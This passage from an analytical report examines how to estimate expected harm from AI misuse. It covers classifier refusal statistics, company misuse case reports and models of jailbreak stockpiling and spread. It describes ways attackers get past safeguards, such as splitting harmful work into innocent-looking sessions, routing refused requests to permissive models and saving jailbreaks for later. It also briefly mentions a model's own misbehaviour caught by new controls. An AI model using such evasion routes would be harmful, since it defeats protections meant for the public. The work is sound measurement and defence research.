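Anterola and colleagues use expected harm to compare the limits that different AI companies set for themselves. One company may describe its limit in terms of what a model can do and another in terms of the harm that might follow, so they try to translate both into dollars per year. For each type of attack, the extra harm due to AI is

*N*_AI × *P*_AI × *h*_AI − *N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀

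Here *N* is the number of attacks per year, *P* is the chance that an attack succeeds and *h* is the harm per successful attack. The subscript 0 marks the values without AI. The results for all types of attack are added up and adjusted for how widely the company makes the model available.

| | Frequency | Chance of success | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Harmful projects per year | Depends on time invested | Add time |
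| Murray and colleagues | Attackers × attacks per attacker | Product of the attack's steps | Left out |
| Anterola and colleagues | Attacks per year | One figure per type of attack | Change a multiplier for access |

Anterola and colleagues illustrate the equation with a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April 2026. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI, and divide this among ten types of attack. For phishing, they assume 80 million attacks a year that cost $10,000 each when they succeed. If AI adds 20 per cent more attacks and these succeed 12 per cent of the time, the extra harm is

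0.20 × 80 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public interface. The calculation covers only the additional attacks. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 80 million phishing attacks from 10 to 12 per cent, phishing would cause another $16 billion of harm, which the general equation would include.

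Some of the inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues assume that break-ins to large companies' networks have a 60 per cent chance of success, because Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 runs. Multiplying the chances of the separate steps, most of which come from an existing ransomware model, gives 8.4 per cent instead. Using the lower figure would reduce the total only to about $52 billion, since 73 per cent of the total comes from phishing and other common attacks that need little skill.

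The multiplier for access has a much larger effect. Anterola and colleagues set it at 1 for public access and 2 for an open-weight model. Safety filters reduce the estimated harm from $67.9 billion to $39.3 billion, and limiting access to vetted users reduces it to $0.32 billion. The researchers guessed these multipliers without sources, and they recommend treating the values as targets for an audit. For example, a company that wanted to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year would have to show that its safeguards reduce exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access.

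The $67.9 billion estimate also leaves out the model's benefits to defenders, who can use AI to find and fix weaknesses. Anterola and colleagues calculate that the total would fall to $43.1 billion if defensive AI prevented half of the extra harm from the low-skill attacks. A full comparison with a world without the model would have to include these benefits.

### Whether uncertain inputs make the result useless

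Expected harm is only as reliable as the numbers that go into it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and Clymer and colleagues say they use a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that risk limits be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same conclusion. A limit in dollars per year would be specific, but evaluators whose estimates differ tenfold could easily disagree about whether a model exceeds it.

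Collecting more data will not fully solve the problem. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to predict haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the models. They also warn that a model covering only some of the ways to cause harm may give a lower bound on the total, and that adding detail without good data can make a model seem more accurate than it is.

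Another problem is that the inputs may depend on one another. A more capable AI system could increase the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes, their chance of success and the damage they cause. Suppose each of these four factors is equally likely to stay the same or to triple. If they vary independently, harm rises 16-fold on average. If they all stay the same or all triple together, the average rise is 41-fold, because half the time the harm is 81 times as large. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence. Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by taking all four factors from the same expert in each run of their simulation.

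Supporters reply that everyone who decides whether to release a model already guesses at the number of attackers and the damage they might do. Writing the guesses down lets others criticise them. If two experts disagree about whether a model is safe, a calculation can show that they agree about the safeguards and differ only on the number of attackers.

Some conclusions also don't depend on the least certain inputs. In the invented example, suppose the number of projects could be anything from 10 to 1,000 a year and the damage per success anything from $10 million to $1 billion. The uplift would be between $300,000 and $3 billion, a 10,000-fold range. But the safeguards would remove 86 per cent of the uplift throughout that range, because both inputs multiply the risk by the same factor with and without safeguards. A company could use the calculation to choose between two sets of safeguards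 even if it had little idea of the total risk. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that models with very different totals can be useful if the same measures help most in each.

Whether the total risk is acceptable does depend on those inputs, though bounds are sometimes enough to decide. If the company's limit were $5 billion a year, the uplift would be acceptable even at the top of the range. If the limit were $1 billion, the calculation would be inconclusive, and the company would need better evidence or stronger safeguards.

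Bounds are useful only if they cover all the important uncertainties. Anterola and colleagues found that the extra harm from public access stays above $1 billion a year even if cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion rather than $500 billion. But they varied only that cost and kept the same guesses about additional attacks and their success. The test therefore makes the conclusion more credible but doesn't cover the whole range of possible results.

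Choosing a cautious value for every input also has a drawback, because the overestimates multiply. If each of four factors is set at three times its best estimate, the product is 81 times the best estimate. Clymer and colleagues worry that evaluations of this kind would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

Another response to weak data is to use words instead of numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines how wars that don't involve great powers might increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. It divides that harm into the rate of attempts, their success rate and their severity, and grades how likely each is to rise. For example, it judges that the spread of AI capabilities to terrorists is unlikely to increase attempts but highly likely to increase their success rate. These grades show which part of the risk might change without implying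 much precision. But they don't measure how large an increase would be, so multiplying them wouldn't give an amount of harm.

### Rare catastrophes

Expected harm is an average, so it can hide the possibility of a catastrophe even when the inputs are perfect. Suppose one model enables 1,000 cyberattacks a year that each do $1 million of damage. Another usually does no damage, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling a $1 trillion disaster. Both have an expected harm of $1 billion a year, but few people would regard them as equally dangerous.

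This criticism predates modern AI. Probe International's *Probability Times Consequence* (1986) objects to defining risk as a product because that gives probability and consequences the same weight. The public worries far more about how bad a nuclear meltdown would be than about how unlikely it is, and engineers learned to regard that attitude as irrational. The attitude is reasonable when a loss is too large to recover from. An insurer can rely on averages because it covers many separate losses and survives the bad years, but a society may not recover from a catastrophe that kills a large part of its population.

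The average also depends heavily on the events that experts find hardest to estimate. Suppose 99 per cent of successful attacks do $10 million of damage and 1 per cent do $10 billion. The average is about $110 million, and $100 million of that comes from the $10 billion attacks. Experts who thought only of typical attacks would put the average near $10 million and underestimate expected harm by a factor of about 11. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their method, which asks experts about average damage even though rare, extreme attacks may account for much of it.

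Such mistakes take a long time to correct through experience. If the chance of a disaster were 1 in 100 a year instead of 1 in 1,000, expected harm would be ten times as high, but there would still be a 90 per cent chance of a decade without a disaster.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, avoid reducing risk to an average by defining it more broadly as a "set of triplets", each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequences. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains that expected damage is one of several measures that can summarise this set. Another is the chance that damage exceeds a given amount. The chance of more than $100 billion of damage in a year would be zero for the model that enables 1,000 small attacks and 1 in 1,000 for the other model.

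Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer this kind of figure, and that researchers should model extreme events separately. The law can also depend on the size of a single event. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues use the $1 billion as a reference point for their annual total, but caution that most of that total comes from small attacks that would each fall far below it.

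Reporting the chance of a catastrophe makes it visible but no easier to estimate. Anterola and colleagues set out the steps of a biological attack in the same way as those of a cyberattack, but found too little evidence to derive a numerical limit. They gave no figures for the number of attempts or the deaths per success, so they could not calculate expected harm as they had for cybercrime, where millions of past attacks provide at least some data.

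## Whether company records can show attempts and harm

A company can count its conversations exactly, but it has to infer which of them were attacks and whether anyone came to harm. Simulating a deployment can predict how often a new model will fail in ordinary use, but not how many people will attack it or what they will do with the answers. To measure attacks and harm, a company depends on what its safeguards flag and what its investigators find.

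### What blocked traffic counts

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test in which researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and sent them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts succeeded 86 per cent of the time without classifiers and 4.4 per cent of the time with them. Both figures are success rates with a known denominator, because every prompt was an attack.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected model for a week, so it also knew what its visitors were doing. Of the 13,960 people who tried, four passed all eight levels, or 1 in 3,490. Among the 339 people who passed at least one level, the rate was about 1 in 85.

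Attacks are not labelled in ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a newer system on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran for a month from 1 December 2025. The system marked 0.05 per cent of requests for refusal, or 1 in 2,000. That is not an attempt rate, because it includes harmless requests and leaves out every attack the system missed.

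Suppose a million conversations contain 10 real attempts, and a classifier refuses 500 conversations, including 9 of the attempts. The other 491 refusals, more than 98 per cent, are false alarms. Counting every refusal as an attempt would overstate the attempt rate fiftyfold. The tenth attempt is among the 999,500 conversations the classifier let through, and it can't be detected from the refusal count.

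This invented classifier is a good one. It catches 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly refuses only about 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations. False alarms still dominate because harmless conversations outnumber attacks by 100,000 to 1. As with an imperfect judge of test attacks, the observed rate mixes real cases with false alarms:

share refused = *da* + *f*(1 − *a*)

where *a* is the attempt rate, *d* is the share of attempts the classifier catches and *f* is the share of harmless conversations it wrongly refuses. The company observes only the left-hand side, so very different attempt rates can produce the same figure:

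| Real attempts per million | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Total refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 491 | 500 |
| 400 | 360 | 40 | 140 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 450 | 550 | 50 | 500 |

Anthropic has described its 0.05 per cent refusal rate on real traffic in two ways. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all production queries refused, while Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries". The two are nearly the same if almost all traffic is harmless, which is probably true. But the second description treats every refusal as a false alarm, so the figure becomes a measure of inconvenience to users. The system also screens only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it would not detect an ordinary hacker or scammer.

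The company also partly chooses the refusal rate, because it sets the classifier's threshold. For some versions, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1 per cent of conversations in WildChat, the public collection. The four systems they compared refused between 0.036 and 0.073 per cent of production traffic. This twofold range is more likely due to differences between the classifiers than to changes in how often people attacked.

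For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately widened its "safety margin", the band of harmless or low-risk requests that its classifiers block to be more certain of stopping dangerous ones. A classifier it added when it returned the model to service flagged harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5.1 raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. If customers moved from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 and sent the same requests, the number blocked would probably rise.

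People who only want to measure a model's ability also trigger these safeguards. The testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 per cent of its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

Human review can remove many of the false alarms. OpenAI has people examine flagged activity in context because automated systems may not fully capture a user's intent. If reviewers read all 500 refusals in the invented example and judged them correctly, they would find the nine attempts, which gives a minimum for the attempt rate. But if they then read 10,000 of the other conversations, chosen at random, they would have only a 1 per cent chance of finding the tenth attempt.

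Companies looking for missed attacks could search the conversations that a safeguard flagged and then cleared, which would be a better place to look than a random sample. In Anthropic's newer system, a first stage that uses little compute passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a more accurate second stage. In a million conversations, that would be 55,000, of which the second stage would clear about 54,500. This search would not find attacks that fooled the first stage.

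### Harmful work in harmless pieces

All these counts depend on recognising an attempt from a single conversation. Someone can divide a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, as GAO's investigators may have done. The company then records no attempt and no failure, even if the person gets usable help.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but that its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer broke the work into smaller sessions. The refusal rate for direct requests was therefore a poor measure of how much help the developer got. In another case, a buyer for Russian defence customers asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, which are all routine work for a purchasing department.

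Sometimes no single conversation reveals the harm. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Its instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no one conversation showed that the studio was telling customers they were talking to humans. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages for the scheme. An analyst could count it as one misuser or as 2.36 million harmful messages, and a count of jailbreaks might miss it.

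Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how hard it is to detect harmful work that is split across requests. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector trained for the purpose scored 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks but 0.76 on split-up requests. Looking at a user's history raised a larger model's score from 0.71 to 0.86. Even with that history, a determined attacker could make the detectors raise many more false alarms.

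Following a user over time also requires the company to know who the user is. In Anthropic's cases, one person producing fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, while a single account run by a reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers. A company calculating the attempt rate per account would count the fake news producer as up to 29 attackers and all the reseller's customers together as at most one.

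### Notable cases without a denominator

The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from spyware to weapons design. It gives detailed evidence that serious misuse happens, but Anthropic chose the cases as the most notable and novel it had found and states that they "aren't typical misuse". The report doesn't give the number of accounts Anthropic investigated or the share of misuse Anthropic thinks it detects. Dividing the number of cases by the number of conversations would therefore give a meaninglessly low attempt rate. The cases also don't show that most people who misuse Claude are spies or skilled criminals.

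Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have served either peaceful or harmful ends. The period is fixed, but readers can't calculate a rate without the number of accounts or conversations searched. It is also unclear how many of the 35 efforts should count as attempts.

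OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also describes individual cases, such as a network in Cambodia that ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia.

In its hacking cases, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist working alone targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14 of them. The activist took 12 to 26 gigabytes of data and built a search engine that exposed people linked to a political movement. Anthropic thinks campaigns like this would previously have needed a team.

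That judgement about scale is plausible, but the investigation had no control group, so unlike the trials with novices, it can't show what the same person would have managed with ordinary tools. The 14 break-ins among 42 targets measure how often the activist got into other people's systems, not how often Claude's safeguards failed. Anthropic also picked the case because it was striking.

In a biological case with a very different outcome, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. The researcher used two of Anthropic's weaker models because the classifiers on stronger ones block such work. Anthropic estimated that the uplift was limited and mainly clerical. It does not claim that the researcher meant any harm, and the same work could help identify dangerous strains early. The records don't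 show the researcher's intention, so this could have been an attack that yielded little or legitimate science that broke the rules.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied a larger group, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. The denominator for these percentages includes only banned accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to classify their methods, so it leaves out any attacker Anthropic never noticed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, although they also saw more attackers using Claude inside networks after breaking in.

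Their risk score adds points for the threat the user poses, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so it isn't a measure of harm either. If they multiplied these, as expected-harm models do, someone who had written working malware but had no known victim would score zero. Adding them keeps such a person on the list, which makes sense when the purpose is to decide whom to investigate. The drawback, as Guru and colleagues point out, is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

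### Harm outside the records

Even a complete archive of conversations would usually end before the harm began. Anthropic says of influence operations, "Our visibility into these operations ends once it's live." Its investigators rely on public research and data from other platforms to find out what happened next.

This can work for material that people publish. Investigators linked one Claude customer to about 70 fake news websites that had published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Most of the articles they identified drew little visible response. The operation would look like thousands of harmful outputs if measured by articles, but its readership suggests that it achieved very little. Neither measure shows whether the articles changed anyone's mind.

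The company learns of other outcomes only by luck. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and then test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed. Anthropic could infer this because the group came back within hours to work out why. If the rocket had flown properly, the group would have had less reason to return, and the record might have contained no result. If attackers come back mainly when something goes wrong, their conversations will make attacks look less successful than they are.

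In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the finished system runs on local models and its own hardware, so it still works and nothing it does will appear in Anthropic's logs.

Some conversations leave no usable record. Providers agree not to keep some business customers' data, and one platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude used this kind of service to hide its content. Openly released models leave no central record, because people can run them on their own computers. Goldstein and Sastry's observed-use stage has the same gap.

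Better safeguards can also keep attempts out of a company's records. The developers of the virologists' platform made it send biology requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic would then see fewer blocked requests even if the virologists asked the same questions. A fall in blocked requests could mean that fewer people are trying, that people have learned to avoid the classifier, or that they have switched to other models.

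### Planted attacks and traced incidents

A company could measure what share of attacks it misses by planting test attacks in its live traffic. Testers would use ordinary-looking accounts, and the staff who review flags would not know which accounts were tests. If the company caught 900 of 1,000 planted attacks, its detection rate would be 90 per cent. If it had also confirmed nine real attacks, it could estimate that ten had occurred (9 / 0.9 = 10).

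The estimate depends on how closely the testers resemble real attackers. If real attackers were harder to spot and the company caught only 45 per cent of them, the same nine cases would imply 20 attempts. The planted attacks would have to include projects split over many days and accounts, or the detection rate would apply only to crude attacks. With so few confirmed cases, chance alone could also make the estimate wrong by a factor of about two.

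Some published tests resemble this. Anthropic's 4.4 per cent comes from synthetic attacks that its researchers generated and ran in a separate evaluation, without the accounts, investigators and ordinary users of the real service. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI replayed a small set of internal situations in which a model had misbehaved, and that new controls caught far more of the misbehaviour. That test covered the model's own actions rather than attacks by users. Neither result measures the share of real attacks that a company detects.

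Planted attacks can't measure harm, since the testers don't carry anything out. To measure it, investigators would have to start with known crimes and work back to the conversations. Brown and colleagues cite the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had reportedly used ChatGPT beforehand, and his questions included whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A search engine could have answered that, so the conversation doesn't establish that ChatGPT made him more able to carry out the attack. It does show that a harmful user's questions may barely stand out.

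One traced incident can't establish a rate, but a systematic series of cases could. Suppose police examined the devices of 200 people convicted of serious attacks and found that 40 had used a particular chatbot for help. If the company had flagged 10 of those 40 beforehand, it would have detected a quarter of the known cases. Investigators could also judge how often the help had mattered in those 40 cases. The results would describe only convicted attackers, because people who gave up, failed unnoticed or were never caught would be missing.

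Tips from outsiders allow an easier version of the same check. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, and a Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. If Anthropic published how many of the operations reported by outsiders its own systems had already detected, readers could roughly estimate its detection rate for influence campaigns. They could not apply that estimate to weapons research, because outsiders can't observe work in a private laboratory the way they can observe public propaganda.

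## Whether the three rates change together

The chain formula is exact only when each rate describes the cases that got past the previous step. Company records rarely include these rates, so analysts use averages from other sources. Multiplying these averages can give a badly wrong result even if each one is correct.

Suppose 10,000 people each try once to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Nearly all of them are curious and have no use for what they get, but 100 are determined to cause harm and are much better at getting past the safeguards.

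| | Attempts | Success rate | Failures | Harm rate | Usable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious users | 9,900 | 5% | 495 | 0% | 0 |
| Determined users | 100 | 60% | 60 | 5% | 3 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 5.55% | 555 | 0.54% | 3 |

Multiplying along the bottom row gives the correct total of 3, because the 0.54 per cent is a share of the 555 failures. Someone who averaged the harm rate over all 10,000 people would get 0.05 per cent, since only 1 in 100 of them is determined. The product would then be

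10,000 × 5.55% × 0.05% ≈ 0.28

which is eleven times too low. The error arises because the people who succeed most often are also the ones who can use what they get. If *s* is a person's chance of success and *h* is the chance that a success gives that person usable help, then

average of *sh* = (average of *s*) × (average of *h*) + covariance of *s* and *h*

The covariance measures how far the two vary together. In the example, it accounts for 2.72 of the 3 usable results. It would be negative if the best jailbreakers were hobbyists and the people planning attacks were bad at jailbreaking, and multiplying the averages would then overstate the danger.

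A change in the mix of users can also change the danger with little effect on the number of attempts. If another 100 determined users arrive, attempts rise by only 1 per cent, but usable results double.

Better safeguards can also change the mix. Suppose new ones halve everybody's chance of success, and nine in ten of the curious users lose interest. The 990 who remain cause about 25 failures, and the determined users cause 30, of which 1.5 are usable. The company's success rate would fall only from 5.6 to 5.0 per cent, and its harm rate would rise fivefold, to 2.7 per cent. Both figures look discouraging even though the safeguards have halved the harm.

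### How much users differ

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week in the summer of 2024. About a quarter of them (231) had tried to get an answer that a chatbot had refused to give, or about two thirds of those who had ever been refused. Entertainment, testing the limits and wanting specific information were about equally common motives, and some people had more than one. One participant wanted a gory scene for a book they were writing.

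These people resemble the curious users in the example, though some of them may have meant harm. The survey counts anyone who had ever tried, so the attempt rate per conversation is probably far lower than a quarter.

Other evidence suggests that a few people cause a large share of failures. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers users publicly on the social network X. The study covered about 50,000 conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok made an image. In 1,526 of them, about 3 per cent, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. Most of the 839 users appeared only once, but the 170 who appeared more than once accounted for 56 per cent of the cases. The nine most active users accounted for 20 per cent, an average of about 34 cases each.

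The true concentration may be higher still, because the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's conversations and would have missed some repeat requests. But they counted only requests that worked, so we can't tell whether the nine asked more often than others, were better at getting Grok to comply, or both. Banning them would reduce attempts in any case, but it would lower the success rate only if they were better at getting Grok to comply.

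### Rates borrowed from different studies

An estimate of harm that multiplies three rates from three different groups doesn't describe any real group of people, even if each source is sound. For example, an analyst could take the attempt rate from a survey of the public, the success rate from expert red-teamers such as those Davies works with at AISI, and the harm rate from a trial with novices such as the one by Hong and colleagues. But the public mostly isn't trying to hurt anyone, and the experts have skills that few attackers share. The novices didn't have to get past any classifiers, so their results don't show what people who can get past them would do with the answers.

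In the invented example, the analyst might apply the determined users' 60 per cent success rate to all 10,000 attempts. Using those users' harm rate as well would give an estimate of 300 usable results, 100 times the true number, while using the curious users' harm rate would give an estimate of zero.

The remedy is to multiply each group's size by its three rates and then add the results. The hardest figure to find is likely to be the size of the smallest and most dangerous group. A company that can't measure it can at least show how the total changes if there are 10, 100 or 1,000 determined users, who in the example would produce 0.3, 3 or 30 usable results.

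Some mismatches are deliberate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, for example, uses testers more skilled than novices as a precaution. That margin of caution can quickly disappear if someone publishes the testers' jailbreak.

### Whether attackers save their best methods

So far, each person's behaviour has been fixed, but people may attack more when attacks work or when the prize is bigger. Murray and colleagues allow for some of this by separating three effects of AI on cybercrime: more attacks, a higher chance of success for each, and a move to larger and better-defended victims. The move to larger victims can push the rates in opposite directions. A gang that switches to victims worth ten times as much but succeeds half as often does five times the damage.

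The 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that the prospect of larger gains later can also reduce attempts now. Using a jailbreak helps the developer discover and block it. A jailbreak that will still work on next year's model may be worth more then, because that model will be more capable. An attacker might therefore save a good one, in which case the attacks that companies see today would make their safeguards look stronger than they are.

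The essay turns this into a small model. Suppose the chance that an unused jailbreak still works halves every *h* months. Suppose also that using it today is worth one unit, and that this value grows by one more unit every *τ* months as models improve. The expected value of waiting *d* months is

*U*(*d*) = 2^(−*d*/*h*) × (1 + *d*/*τ*)

Waiting pays as long as the value grows faster, in percentage terms, than the chance of survival shrinks. The value grows at a rate of 1/(*τ* + *d*) and the chance shrinks at a rate of (ln 2)/*h*. Setting the two equal gives the best delay:

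*d** = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*, or zero if this is negative

The essay sets *τ* to 4.3 months, which is the recent doubling time for the length of tasks that AI models can complete, according to the testing organisation METR. With a half-life of 12 months, the best delay is about 13 months. By then, the jailbreak has slightly less than an even chance of still working, but it would be worth four times as much if it did.

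The answer depends heavily on the half-life:

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | none | 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 5 years | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 |

An attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life under about three months should use it at once. Jailbreaks that the developer knows about probably fall in this range. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 30 June it had a classifier that blocked over 99 per cent of attempts to use a method Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic had unusually strong reasons to hurry, because the US government had restricted the model over that report.

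A secret jailbreak could last much longer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. The five years in the last row is an estimate the essay cites for secret flaws in ordinary software. Nobody has a comparable figure for jailbreaks, but five years is probably too long, because a new model can stop an old jailbreak from working even if the company never learned of it.

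### Testing the essay's assumptions

The assumption that value grows in a straight line matters as much as the half-life. The essay acknowledges that it could be wrong in either direction. If value doubled every 4.3 months instead of growing by one unit, the expected value of waiting would be

2^(*d*/*τ* − *d*/*h*)

which rises forever whenever *τ* is shorter than *h*. An attacker with a 12-month half-life would never use the jailbreak while progress continued. If value instead stopped growing once it had doubled, the best delay would be 4.3 months. The 13 months is therefore only one answer in a range from a few months to never.

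The model also leaves out impatience. A criminal may need money now or expect to be in prison next year. If a payoff loses half its value to the attacker with each year of delay, a 12-month half-life has the same effect as a 6-month one would for a patient attacker. The best delay drops to about four months, and waiting improves the expected payoff by only a fifth, which is too little for many people to bother waiting.

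A careful attacker could use a jailbreak a little now, on an account that attracts no attention, and still be able to use it later. The equation leaves out this option because it assumes the attacker uses a jailbreak only once. The more safely an attacker can use it early, the less reason they have to wait.

The essay's other main assumption is that attackers plan ahead like this. It says some well-funded groups are reasonably likely to be stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence that they are. The closest large body of data concerns ordinary software. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) analysed more than two million records of attacks seen by the security company Symantec and found that most attackers were slow to adopt new methods. When two attacks on the same machine came 1,000 days apart, the second still used the same flaw as the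 first in about 20 per cent of cases.

These attackers also delay, but they do so because building a new attack takes effort, and they put it off for as long as the old one works. The attackers in the essay, by contrast, have already built the new method and are choosing not to use it. If AI misusers are mostly work-averse, they have no unused attacks ready for the next model. But a fix may then prompt them to build something new, so a success rate measured just after a fix could be unusually low.

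Allodi and colleagues couldn't link attacks to individual attackers, and their theory covers only attackers who target many ordinary machines. It leaves out specialised groups that pursue a few valuable targets, and those groups are the most likely to keep a stockpile. The essay's argument is therefore weak as a description of the average attacker but more plausible for states and a few rich gangs.

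Some evidence suggests that people hide jailbreaks. *Do Anything Now* (2023) traced how jailbreaks spread between online communities. Most appeared first on Reddit or the chat platform Discord, and reached other websites an average of 23 days later. One Discord group's jailbreaks took 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because members had asked one another not to post them publicly, to avoid detection. But the members shared the jailbreaks with one another, so they were concealing a method rather than saving it for a better model.

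If some attackers hold back, attacks recorded in production traffic would understate what attackers can do. Paid red-teamers have no reason to hold back, so their success rates would be less biased, provided they are as inventive as the attackers. The release of a much more capable model could then raise all three rates together, because attackers would use methods they had saved, skilled newcomers would find the model worth attacking, and each success would give the attacker more help.

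### A jailbreak that suddenly works for everyone

Clymer and colleagues simulated a different kind of shock, in which a universal jailbreak appears overnight. Simulated novices start harmful projects at random times. Once the jailbreak appears, the model helps all of them as much as it would with no safeguards, including those already partway through a project. The researchers ran the simulation many times and tracked how much harm per year the successful projects implied.

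Risk rose quickly and then levelled off at a higher value. With the example settings, it took three months to cross the company's limit. The company responds within one month, so it would act in time. The delay exists because a novice who gets full access to the model still has weeks or months of work to do.

Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts stays the same even after the jailbreak appears. This is the assumption most likely to fail, because news that a model will now help with anything could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. In the earlier invented example with 100 projects a year, losing the safeguards raised expected damage from $60 million to $250 million a year. If the news also tripled the number of projects, expected damage would be $750 million a year.

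A surge of newcomers wouldn't necessarily leave the company too little time to respond, because they would be starting from nothing. If a project takes at least two months, nobody who begins on the day of the jailbreak can succeed within the one-month response period. The risk would climb more steeply after that and might cross the limit before three months, but the company would still have some time to act.

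The greater danger is that people would change how they use the model. The calculation assumes that novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more. Someone who expects a fix within weeks has good reason to ask for everything at once and save the answers. Repairing the safeguards after a month wouldn't remove the instructions people had already saved. The one-month period is therefore safe only if the later stages of a project still need the model's help.

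### What happens when a method becomes known

Researchers could test whether publishing a jailbreak changes the attempt rate by counting how often people used it before and after publication. No company appears to have released such figures. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks includes how easily others can obtain the method, but the company's account of the Fable 5 case doesn't include how many people used the jailbreak.

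Outside researchers have had to find substitutes for companies' traffic. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detector keeps up with new jailbreaks. They considered it infeasible to use companies' traffic because of privacy restrictions, so they simulated each jailbreak's popularity over time from votes on a website where people shared jailbreaks in 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later. Retraining it weekly on its own verdicts kept the share it missed to about 0.3 per cent.

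The simulation shows that the kinds of attack in circulation changed, though slowly enough for a detector to follow. It can't show whether people made more attempts, because votes for a jailbreak record that people liked it and are weak evidence of how often anyone used it. People who adopt a newly published method may also have switched from another one, so the new method could become more popular without any change in the attempt rate.

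In the game Tensor Trust, players attack one another's AI defences and can see the attacks made against them. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) reports that players reused the attacks that had beaten them far more often than those that had nearly worked. Texts that players had first received from an opponent made up 23.2 per cent of successful attacks. Players also changed their defences after a defeat, and similar attacks then worked less often. An attack's success therefore led to more attempts of the same kind, but also lowered their success rate. However, players have nothing to lose and play in order to attack, so the game is poor evidence about how many people would take up a real jailbreak.

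Determined groups may share methods in the same way. The Cognitive Revolution podcast page *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that Cambridge researchers found cells of the armed group Boko Haram training one another to jailbreak language models. If that second-hand account is right, skill in one cell raises the success rate of others.

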